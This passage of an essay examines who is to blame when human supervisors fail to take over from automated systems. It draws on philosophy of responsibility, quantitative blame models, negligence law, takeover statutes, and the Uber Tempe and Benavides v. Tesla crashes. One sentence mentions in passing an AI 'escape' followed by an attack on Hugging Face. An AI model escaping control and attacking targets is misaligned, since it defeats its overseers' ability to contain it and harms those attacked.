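The most thorough remedy is to hide the outcome. The flood experiment shows the effect of doing this, because the committee members heard the same evidence with no flood to influence them. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careless before they learn what happened. They think this may be the only way to remove the bias completely, but it would be very difficult in practice because jurors can usually guess from the existence of a trial that something went wrong.

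Investigators of automated systems have an advantage because cars, aircraft and software agents leave detailed logs. The blind procedure suggested earlier for videos of near-crashes would also work with these logs. Experienced supervisors would review a log without knowing the outcome and say whether they would step in. If only 6 of 25 would, the operator's failure to act was typical of people doing that job. The reviewers must not have heard of the accident, which rules out most experts after a famous crash. They also need to see the log at its original speed while facing the other demands the operator faced, because anyone given an hour to study thirty seconds of data will notice more than the operator could.

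## Responsibility under each standard

Removing a judge's biases doesn't settle what it takes for a supervisor to deserve blame. Defenders of the foresight standard can put their case as a short argument:

1. A supervisor is to blame for not stepping in only if they could have known that it was necessary and could have acted.
2. This supervisor could not have known in time.
3. So this supervisor is not to blame for not stepping in.

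The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but each needs some care.

### What a person must know and control

The first premise combines two conditions that philosophers usually accept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The person must have had enough control over what they did (the control condition) and been sufficiently aware of what they were doing and what might follow (the knowledge condition). In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he doesn't seem to be to blame, unless his ignorance was his own fault.

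A person can be to blame for a harm without strictly knowing that it would happen. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man who poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. The man had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he did not strictly know that it was arsenic, but he is no less to blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* notes that, for this kind of reason, philosophers tend to treat foresight of consequences as true belief rather than knowledge. A supervisor who correctly believes that a car will hit a cyclist, and lets it happen, is not excused because the belief was poorly supported.

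Philosophers also disagree about how specific the belief must be. Some think the person must have believed that exactly this kind of harm could follow, while others think expecting a more general kind of harm is enough. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's staff could have expected another escape but not the choice of target. The general version suits supervision better, because part of a supervisor's job is to deal with failures that nobody has listed in advance.

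Another dispute is whether the person must have the belief in mind at the time. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems to be to blame, even though they weren't thinking of the danger. If only conscious beliefs counted, people could also escape blame by not thinking about what they were doing. The first premise is consistent with these cases because it requires only that the supervisor could have known, and the babysitter could have remembered.

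"Could have acted" is just as easy to misread. In the philosophy thesis *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) distinguishes being physically able to intervene from being able to do so in practice, which requires enough time and a good understanding of the system. The Lion Air crew were physically able to move the cutout switches at any time, but they first had to recognise that doing so would help. Some philosophers treat the knowledge condition as part of the control condition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. Takeovers give some support to this view, because the time a supervisor spends working out what is wrong reduces the time left to act.

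Whether the second premise is true depends on which driver the judge has in mind. In the case of the truck with flashing hazard lights, the careful driver had more than enough time. The driver reading a phone looked up too late to know in time, but could have known if they had been paying attention, as the job required.

The premise is safest when even a careful person would have had a negative margin. In one of Porter's examples, Jacinta is travelling in a self-driving car when a small child runs into the road. Because of striped shadows from the trees, the car detects the child a few seconds late. The car then signals Jacinta to take over, but she has less time than she needs, and the car hits the child. The argument clears Jacinta of blame for what she did in those seconds, but it doesn't cover what anyone did earlier.

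### Blame for an earlier choice

The phone driver may have been helpless by the time they looked up but still be to blame for picking up the phone. Philosophers call blame derivative when it comes from an earlier act for which the person was directly to blame. Holly Smith calls an act that leaves someone ignorant of what they later need to know a "benighting act". For example, John might have thrown away the fitness centre's operating booklet unread, or walked past a sign describing what the button did.

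This reply is compatible with the foresight standard because it applies the same two conditions to the moment when the driver reached for the phone.

The earlier choice must also have made a difference. Suppose the driver of the car that normally brakes at 4 m/s² was reading a phone when the car failed to brake for the truck. A driver watching the road would have had a margin of −1.0 seconds and would have crashed too. The phone user took an unjustified risk, but using the phone did not cause the crash. This conclusion changes if a careful driver would have known that the car could miss stationary vehicles and would have braked before the car was due to.

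If two drivers read their phones for ten seconds on the same road, the automated system may fail in only one of the cars. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman holds that people are to blame for deciding to do wrong, and that the consequences don't make them any more blameworthy. On his view, the two drivers are equally to blame. This is hard to reconcile with the ordinary practice of blaming someone for an injury as well as for the act that led to it, but it avoids blaming one driver more for bad luck.

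Zimmerman also uses earlier choices to argue that people are to blame much less often than we think. If John didn't realise that throwing away the booklet was wrong, he has an excuse for throwing it away too, unless he was to blame for not realising this. He would be to blame for that only because of a still earlier choice, and so on back to a choice he made while aware that it was wrong. Few drivers who glance at a phone are thinking at that moment that they are doing wrong.

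Critics reply that beliefs can count toward blame without being conscious. A driver who was told to watch the road still believes, while reading a message, that they should be watching it. This reply doesn't cover a supervisor whose mind wanders. In that case, blame has to rest on something the supervisor did choose, such as starting a shift without enough sleep.

Responsibility is harder to judge when someone accepts an impossible role. Suppose an employer asks one person to supervise 40 software agents, each able to do something irreversible before anyone could assess an alert. A judge who blames the supervisor for taking the job has to show that the supervisor could have known it was impossible and had a reasonable chance to refuse. The designer and employer usually have better data on response times than the person they hire. Refusing might also leave the supervisor without a livelihood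 and protect nobody, because someone else would take the job. A supervisor who discovers the problem and keeps quiet while others rely on them has a weaker excuse than one who reports it.

### Does "ought" depend on the facts or the evidence?

Even if a supervisor is not to blame, perhaps they still ought to have stepped in. Some philosophers think that what a person ought to do depends on all the facts, including those nobody knows. On this view, a driver who fails to brake for an undetectable fault does the wrong thing but has an excuse. Others think it depends on the person's evidence, in which case the driver does nothing wrong.

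The philosopher Frank Jackson devised a well-known test case in 1991. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint that is not serious. Drug A will relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and the doctor has no way of telling which is which. Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, relief is worth 90 and death is worth −1,000. The expected values are then

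A: 90

B or C: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450.

Almost everyone agrees that the doctor should prescribe drug A. But if what she ought to do depends on the facts, she ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure. Prescribing A would then be wrong, and she would know it, because she knows that A is not the best drug. To try to do what the facts require, she would have to guess between B and C and risk the patient's life.

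Defenders of the fact-based view argue that if a colleague who has seen the test results tells the doctor she ought to prescribe B, the colleague seems to be correcting her about what she ought to do. Their opponents reply that the advice gives her new evidence, which changes what she ought to do. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "ought". Both sides can agree that a sensible doctor without the results prescribes A, and that nobody should blame her for it.

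In a takeover, the right action under uncertainty may be one that a fully informed observer would never choose. Suppose an alert means either that nothing is wrong or that an agent is about to destroy records. A fully informed observer would let the harmless agent carry on or shut the dangerous one down permanently. A supervisor who can't tell which it is should probably pause the agent and investigate. An inquiry that judges the pause with full information can always find fault with it, as a needless delay if the agent was harmless or a half-measure if it was dangerous. The foresight standard can therefore require a different action from the hindsight standard, not just judge the same action more leniently.

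### Causes and compensation

The argument from blame is no reason to exclude full information from an investigation into causes. The victim's medical bills are also the same whether or not anyone could have foreseen the injury.

Full information can be necessary to work out what someone owes. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, where a cold costs the neighbour $300. Before anyone is ill, the spraying imposes an expected cost of $30 (10% of $300). Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one in three chance (10/30) that the spraying caused it, so the farmer would owe a third of $300, or $100.

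The larger figure is not an example of hindsight bias, though it looks like one. Among 100 such neighbours, 30 would catch a cold, and paying each of them $100 would cost the farmer $3,000. Paying all 100 neighbours $30 each would cost the same, but some of the money would go to people who stayed well. The same arithmetic would apply to a faulty software update that raised a fleet's crash rate by half. If the company could tell from its logs which crashes the update had caused, it could compensate those victims in full instead of paying every crash victim a third of their losses.

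Knowing the cause doesn't determine who should pay. Chockler and Halpern also consider a father killed when his child pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity. The child caused the death but might bear no blame, and the same can be true of a supervisor. There are reasons other than blame for making someone pay. A company that profits from automation can usually insure against accidents, spread the cost among its customers and improve the system. An employee who had no time to act can do none of these things. If the company pays, the victim is compensated and no one has to pretend that the employee could have prevented the harm.

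### Who answers when the margin was negative?

When no careful person in the supervisor's position could have acted in time, the next people to consider are those who put the supervisor there. Porter argues that using an autonomous system means delegating a task to it. Users such as Jacinta delegate when they switch the system on, while the people who design, constrain and approve it delegate earlier. Porter traces responsibility back to both groups, even if neither had control or could foresee the harm when it happened.

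Porter distinguishes two kinds of responsibility, attributability and blameworthiness. A harm is attributable to people if it is theirs in a way that makes them open to moral appraisal. They are also blameworthy if they were negligent in deciding to delegate, or if they left moral values out of their risk assessment and the system's purpose did not morally justify the risk. Porter acknowledges that this is a strict standard.

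A designer can fail this test even when judged without hindsight. In the car-and-truck example, the choice to brake at 4 m/s² left even an attentive driver too little time. The designer could have calculated this before selling any cars, knowing only that silent failures were possible and roughly how long drivers take to respond. Under the foresight standard, the failure counts against the designer rather than the driver.

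Employers are responsible for the conditions they control, such as how many systems each supervisor watches, how long shifts last and what other work the supervisor does. If a designer specifies two supervisors and the employer provides one, any resulting negative margin is mainly the employer's fault. If the employer followed the designer's instructions and had no reason to doubt them, the designer bears more of the responsibility.

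Sometimes a system causes harm even though nobody was careless. Porter describes a "semantic gap" between what designers want a system to do and what they can write down in a specification. The gap arises because the system's surroundings are complex, the system may change as it learns, and it takes over tasks that used to rely on human judgement. Other philosophers infer that some harms fall into a "responsibility gap", where no human had enough control or knowledge to be responsible.

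Porter rejects that inference because people chose to delegate to a system whose behaviour they could not fully predict. Her reply is convincing about attributability, but the designers and users may not be blameworthy, even by her strict test, if they took proper care and the benefits justified the risk. It can then be correct to say that nobody is to blame, though the company may still owe the victim an explanation and compensation.

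### Responsibility as 1/(k+1)

Chockler and Halpern turn responsibility and blame into numbers. They start from causation, using a model in which each relevant fact is a variable and equations describe how the variables affect one another. If a person's act was a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. If the act was not a cause, its responsibility is 0. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a responsibility of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

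The same definition applies to omissions. If a supervisor could have prevented a harm by pressing a stop button and didn't, the omission was decisive and the supervisor has a responsibility of 1. If the system stops only when two people press their buttons, and neither does, each has a responsibility of 1/2. If either could have stopped it alone, each has a responsibility of 1. The numbers therefore don't have to add up to 1, and a supervisor's responsibility isn't reduced when a colleague could also have stopped the system alone.

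Responsibility in this sense uses the full facts, as the hindsight standard does. Blame, in Chockler and Halpern's sense, brings in what the person believed before acting:

blame = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × responsibility in that situation).

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of the marksmen knows who has them, and all ten fire. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10 each.

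Now take a supervisor who did not press the stop button when pressing it would have prevented the harm. The responsibility is 1. If the supervisor reasonably gave a 5% chance that stepping in was needed, the blame is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05.

If a clear warning had raised that chance to 60%, the blame would be 0.6. The result depends on whose beliefs go into the formula, and when. Suppose the warning appeared on the screen while the supervisor was reading a phone:

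| Beliefs used | Chance that stepping in was needed | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor believed | 5% | 0.05 |
| What the supervisor should have believed | 60% | 0.6 |
| What everyone believes after the harm | 100% | 1 |

The first two rows are versions of the foresight standard, and the third is the hindsight standard. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 when calculated from the doctor's own beliefs, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known this and measured the patient's blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used all three sets of beliefs. The formula works with any of them, so it can't determine which standard is right.

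*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. The 1/(k+1) measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility within a group better than either a test of whether each person's answer was decisive or a measure of how far off each person's count was. These results don't show whether participants assigned responsibility fairly.

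A supervisor with a low blame score may still have made a bad decision, because the formula leaves out the losses that intervening would cause. Intervention is justified when p × L > C, so a supervisor with a score of 0.05 made a serious mistake if pressing the button would have caused almost no loss. A supervisor with a score of 0.6 was right to wait if pressing it would have caused a loss nearly as large as the harm. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, and they accept that a moral verdict needs both.

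The result also depends on which variables the modeller uses to describe the omission, and Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that this choice may not be obvious. For the driver with a margin of −1.0 seconds, one model might allow braking at any time after the fault. The failure to brake early is then decisive, and the driver's responsibility is 1. Another model might allow only the responses that a human could manage after the first warning. None of these would have prevented the crash, so the driver's responsibility is 0.

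### The human's share of a decision

Another measure is meant for people who work with automation day after day. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, calculate how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the human and not from the machine. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

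where Z is the action that the human and machine end up taking, and p(z) is the probability of each possible action. The human's share is

responsibility = H(Z | automation) / H(Z),

the uncertainty about the action that remains once the automation's information and choices are known, divided by the uncertainty there was to begin with.

Suppose a system recommends stopping a process half the time and continuing it the other half, and a human makes the final decision. If the human follows each recommendation 90% of the time, the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the recommendation is known is 0.47 bits out of 1, so the human's share of responsibility is 47%. If the human follows it 99% of the time, the share is 8%. A human who always follows the recommendation has a share of 0, even with full authority to refuse.

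Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that classifies possible targets while a human decides whether to engage them. They assume that the human makes the best use of all the information and values the outcomes as the designers do. If the automation is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, the human's share falls below 20%. They conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, because the person may make the final decision and still contribute very little. They warn that such a person can become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame when the system fails.

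Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, tried the model in an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor signals that a milk tank is empty, an operator starts an automatic wash. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and sends a false signal, and the wash ruins the milk. Each such mistake costs an average of 5,040 shekels, while checking a tank that really is empty costs 750 shekels in lost production.

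The sensors are so reliable that even when the operator suspects a false signal, the tank is empty 99.8% of the time. Checking then costs an average of 748 shekels, compared with about 11 for starting the wash. The best policy is therefore always to obey the signal, which gives the operator a zero share of the responsibility. Yet when the researchers described a case of an operator who obeyed a false signal and ruined 2,000 litres of milk, the shift supervisor and two senior managers held the operator fully responsible. Only five people took part, and the researchers call their answers anecdotal.

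The managers may have been partly right. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours. Given the factory's costs, checking is worthwhile if the chance of a false signal is above 13%. An operator who knew about the refill should have checked. The zero describes a policy averaged over all signals, so it doesn't show whether the operator should have asked the supervisor about this one.

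A human's share of the variation also doesn't measure how useful their contribution is. A human who ignores the system and decides by coin toss has a share of 100%, while one who carefully checks every recommendation and overrides 1% of them might have a share of only 8%, even if those overrides prevent every disaster.

### Judging a single decision

Entropy requires a record of many decisions, so Douer and Meyer later developed measures for a single event. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, calculate how much of the information behind a decision came from the human, and how reasonable the chosen action was given everything the human knew. The second measure is

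reasonableness = e^U(chosen action) / e^U(best action),

where U is the expected value of an action on the information available at the time. The best action scores 1, and worse ones score less.

In their example, a system reports a signal, such as a fault or a fraud, that the human should accept if it is real. From the system's report alone, the chance that it is real is 72%. From the human's own observation alone, it is 1%. The two together give about 8%. A correct decision is worth 10, accepting a false signal costs 10, and rejecting a real one costs 20. The expected values are

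accept: 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4

reject: −0.08 × 20 + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6.

The human rejects the signal, which turns out to be real. The human supplied 79% of the information behind the decision, by Douer and Meyer's first measure. The decision scores 1 on their second measure, meaning it was fully reasonable, even though it led to a loss of 20. A judge who looked only at the result would see that the person overruled a correct warning.

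The reasonableness score depends on the units used to measure value. An action worth 1 unit less than the best one scores 37%. If the analyst measures the same values in units a tenth of the size, the difference becomes 10 and the score falls to less than 0.01%. The score can show that an action was the best available, but it does not reliably measure how bad another action was.

None of these measures includes response time. Chockler and Halpern's method can represent it only if the modeller adds variables for it, and Douer and Meyer list the effects of time as future work. A driver who brakes at full force one second too late has made a fully reasonable choice by the 2023 measure, so an investigator has to calculate the time margin separately.

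The 2023 measure can also give an inattentive driver a high score, because it uses only the information the human had. A driver reading a phone might see no sign of danger, so doing nothing could score 1. To avoid this, an investigator could calculate the score from what a careful driver would have seen, as Chockler and Halpern allow for what a person should have believed.

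## Which standard the law applies

Courts don't calculate degrees of responsibility with formulas like these. After a failed takeover, they usually ask whether somebody was negligent, which is a question about foresight. They also ask what caused the harm, and for that they use everything learned since, so a single case can involve both standards.

### Negligence

A person is negligent if they fail to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in their position. In the English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the court judged a hospital by what was foreseeable at the time of the accident. In 1947, a contaminated spinal anaesthetic had paralysed two patients. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules in disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Lord Denning, one of the judges, said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." The court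 found no negligence because doctors learned of the danger of such cracks only after the accident.

The law judges a person's conduct by what a reasonable person would have done, rather than by that person's own abilities. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, experienced one. By the same logic, a supervisor gets no allowance for being tired or inexperienced. The legal standard is therefore close to that of the careful person described earlier.

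American courts often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which someone is negligent if they leave out a precaution and

B < P × L,

which is the earlier rule for a justified intervention, with B, the burden of the precaution, in place of the cost of intervening.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that the formula doesn't work for some kinds of oversight. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool because it finds patterns in scans that no doctor can see. Doctors can't check the tool's output no matter how much effort they put in, so B is effectively infinite and they are not negligent for failing to check. But the hospital could still have been careless in relying on a check that nobody could perform.

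Htin also warns that when nobody can say what precautions were reasonable, courts may infer carelessness from the accident itself. An engineer can often trace a crash to a broken bolt and say whether anyone should have noticed it. But even the developers of a neural network may not know why it failed, which leaves the outcome as the main evidence. The flood experiment showed that this can easily happen even when jurors are instructed to ignore hindsight.

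### The last clear chance

Under an older common-law rule, injured people who had been careless could recover nothing. Judges softened this with the doctrine of "last clear chance", which made the other party pay if they had the final opportunity to avoid the harm. The doctrine began with *Davies v Mann* (1842), in which a wagon going too fast ran over a donkey that its owner had left on a road with its front legs tied. The owner had been careless, but he won because the wagon driver could still have avoided the animal.

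The last clear chance doctrine focuses on the last moment when someone could have prevented the harm, but it is not a pure hindsight test. A chance was "clear" only if the person knew of the danger or would have discovered it by being as attentive as the law required.

Courts developed the doctrine for disputes between an injured person and the person who injured them, not for dividing blame between a driver and a manufacturer. If they extended it to automation, they would nearly always blame the human supervisor, because the designer's choices came years earlier. Yet those choices can leave the supervisor without a clear chance to prevent the harm. The driver whose car normally brakes at 4 m/s² had no such chance, because the margin was −1.0 seconds.

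In 1945 Britain replaced the rule that a careless plaintiff recovers nothing with a system that divides damages according to fault, and Florida did the same in 1973. The last clear chance doctrine survives mainly in the few American jurisdictions that kept the old rule. Manufacturers still use similar reasoning when they argue that only the driver could have prevented a crash.

### When the law expects a takeover

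Under negligence law, a court decides when a person should have acted. Legislators have written more specific rules for some automated systems.

| Rule | When the human must take over | If the system gives no warning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Road Traffic Act, section 1b | On request, or when obvious circumstances require it | The human must act if the signs are obvious | In force since June 2017 |
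| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | By the end of the transition period | The human has immunity for how the car drives | Full regime planned for the second half of 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 14 | No fixed moment | The design must help people detect anomalies | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

Section 1b of the German act lets drivers turn away from the road while a highly or fully automated system is driving, as long as they stay alert enough to take over. They must take over without undue delay if the system requests it, or if they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

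The second duty covers some silent failures. If a car drifts onto the edge of a motorway and the rumble strip shakes the seat for six seconds while the driver reads, a court could find that the driver should have noticed. If the car fails to detect a stationary truck, a driver who is allowed to read may get no obvious sign before the crash. The first warning under section 1b is therefore the first sign that would reach someone looking away, even if an earlier sign was visible through the windscreen.

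After an accident, German law presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver shows otherwise. The car must record when control passes between the driver and the system, and when the system requests a takeover or has a technical fault. This record can prove that the system made no request, but the driver may still have to argue that there was no obvious need to take over.

Britain's act gives the person in the driving seat, whom it calls the "user-in-charge", immunity from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives while an authorised system is driving. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance. Under the act, a vehicle counts as driving autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention", so a system that needs a supervisor can't qualify.

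When the person needs to take over driving, the car issues a "transition demand", the Act's term for a takeover request. This starts a transition period, and the immunity ends when the person takes control or the period runs out. Unlike Regulation 157, the Act doesn't set a number of seconds. It requires the period to be long enough for the person to prepare and take control, and requires the car to deal safely with someone who doesn't respond.

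If the period for taking over is 10 seconds, a person who is still reading after 9 seconds is immune from prosecution for how the car drives, but after 11 seconds they have a driver's legal duties. Even then, the ordinary British test for careless driving is a foresight standard. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a court compares the driver with a careful and competent one, and considers the circumstances the driver knew about or could be expected to know about.

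In the rumble-strip example, the British user would probably be immune because the car made no demand, whereas the German driver might be liable. The British rule is easier to apply without hindsight, since the time of a demand can be checked in a log. The German rule gives people more reason to respond to trouble the car hasn't detected. In Britain, the victim's compensation doesn't depend on a prosecution, because a separate 2018 law makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself.

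Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates design. Providers of high-risk AI systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

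Article 14 is a foresight rule too, since it covers risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It doesn't specify a response time or require a provider to show what share of people would step in successfully. It also doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the EU regulates under their own safety laws. Chiodo and colleagues criticise it as simplistic because it doesn't account for the different roles a human can have. For example, someone who can only halt a machine needs different support from someone who shapes its decisions throughout.

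The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, was there to take over if something went wrong. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash gives this sequence:

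| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg and the system classifies her as a vehicle | Has begun looking down |
| 5.2 s | A laser sensor detects her, and the system classifies her as an unknown object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | The system classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
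| 1.5 s | The system finds her partly in its path and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | The system finds her fully in its path but holds back its response for one second | Looks up at about 1 s |
| 0.2 s | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | The operator's input switches the automation off | Takes the steering wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Each time the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Uber had built in a one-second delay so the car wouldn't brake for false alarms. It had also disabled the Volvo's factory emergency braking while its own system was driving.

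At 44 mph, a car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² has to start braking about 1.3 seconds before impact to stop in time. The alert came over a second too late for that, so it was in effect a silent failure for Vasquez. Her only useful warning was the sight of Herzberg in the road, and she looked up too late to stop before hitting her.

Police opinion changed as the evidence came in. Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said it would have been difficult to avoid whether a computer or a human was driving. Three months later, a police report called the crash "entirely avoidable". Investigators calculated that an attentive driver could have reacted 143 feet (44 m) from Herzberg and stopped about 43 feet (13 m) short of her.

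The car would have covered that distance in 2.2 seconds, which leaves a margin of about 0.9 seconds. But an attentive supervisor might first have waited to see whether the car would brake, and a one-second wait would have used up the margin. Uber employed Vasquez to watch for failures in an experimental system, so it is fair to expect more readiness from her than from an ordinary driver. Still, "entirely avoidable" is stronger than the calculation supports.

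The NTSB concluded more cautiously that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about their tendency to become complacent. The NTSB reconstructed the crash with full information, but it judged what an attentive operator could have done using only what such a person could have seen.

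In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. She recommended that police find out what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen that night", which is the foresight question. She asked it partly because the video circulating in public probably didn't show the scene accurately.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under Arizona law, negligent homicide requires that the defendant failed to perceive a serious risk that a reasonable person would have perceived, while endangerment requires that the defendant knew of such a risk and consciously disregarded it.

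The plea therefore rests on foresight, judged by her own awareness rather than a reasonable person's. It doesn't depend on the death, because endangerment covers creating a risk whether or not anyone is hurt. The death still mattered in practice, since prosecutors would probably not have heard of an operator who looked at a phone on an uneventful drive.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, on. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. Autopilot would have limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached for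 it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

The car had detected the stop sign, the parked vehicle and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and didn't brake. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact. At 62 mph, a car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² has to start braking 1.85 seconds before it would hit an obstacle to stop in time. Even a driver who braked the instant the alert appeared would have hit the Chevrolet at about 20 mph.

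However, McGee knew that the car would not stop at signs, so for a careful driver with that knowledge, the first warning was the stop sign itself, which came much earlier. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, which is 11 seconds away at that speed. That left about nine seconds to start braking.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had made this kind of inattention more likely. They said Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for, monitored drivers too weakly and failed to brake for the obstacle. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months. He often got round them by parking briefly and turning Autopilot back on. Tesla recorded this but didn't significantly restrict his use of the system. McGee testified that he had expected the car to avoid a crash, although he understood that he was responsible for driving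 it.

In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he had ignored its warnings. Tesla added that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the collision and that tests of the most advanced models confirmed this. This second argument is a good answer to the claim that the car should have braked, but a weaker one to the claim that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off that road.

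One of the plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. Under last-clear-chance reasoning, that might have decided the case in Tesla's favor. The court instead held that an injury can have several legal causes and that a legal cause need not be the main one, so a jury could consider what Tesla did long before those five seconds.

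In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The jury gave percentages rather than reasons, so the standards have to be inferred from the law it applied. McGee's 67% reflects negligence, because a careful driver would have been watching the road. The claims against Tesla were for strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, but both tests for a defective design still depend on foresight. One is whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect in a reasonably foreseeable use. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced foreseeable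 risks. Jurors use all the facts to decide whether the defect contributed to the crash.

Some of the evidence against Tesla meets the foresight standard better than the rest. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers more effectively. Tesla could have acted on these recommendations before 2019, though it contends that NHTSA rejected them. NHTSA later found that Autopilot's controls did not sufficiently ensure attention, which led to a recall in 2023. That finding may help show that the design was unsafe, but it can't show what Tesla knew in 2019.

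Causation was the plaintiffs' weakest point. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. The court held that the plaintiffs could get a trial without proving for certain that McGee wouldn't have reached for his phone anyway. Nobody can verify Tesla's 33% share of the fault by observing what would have happened if McGee had driven a different car.

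Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three state attorneys general support the company. If the court upholds liability, they want it to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, or about $127 million.

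The plaintiffs argue that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the judgment (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

### Does the law ask too much of supervisors?

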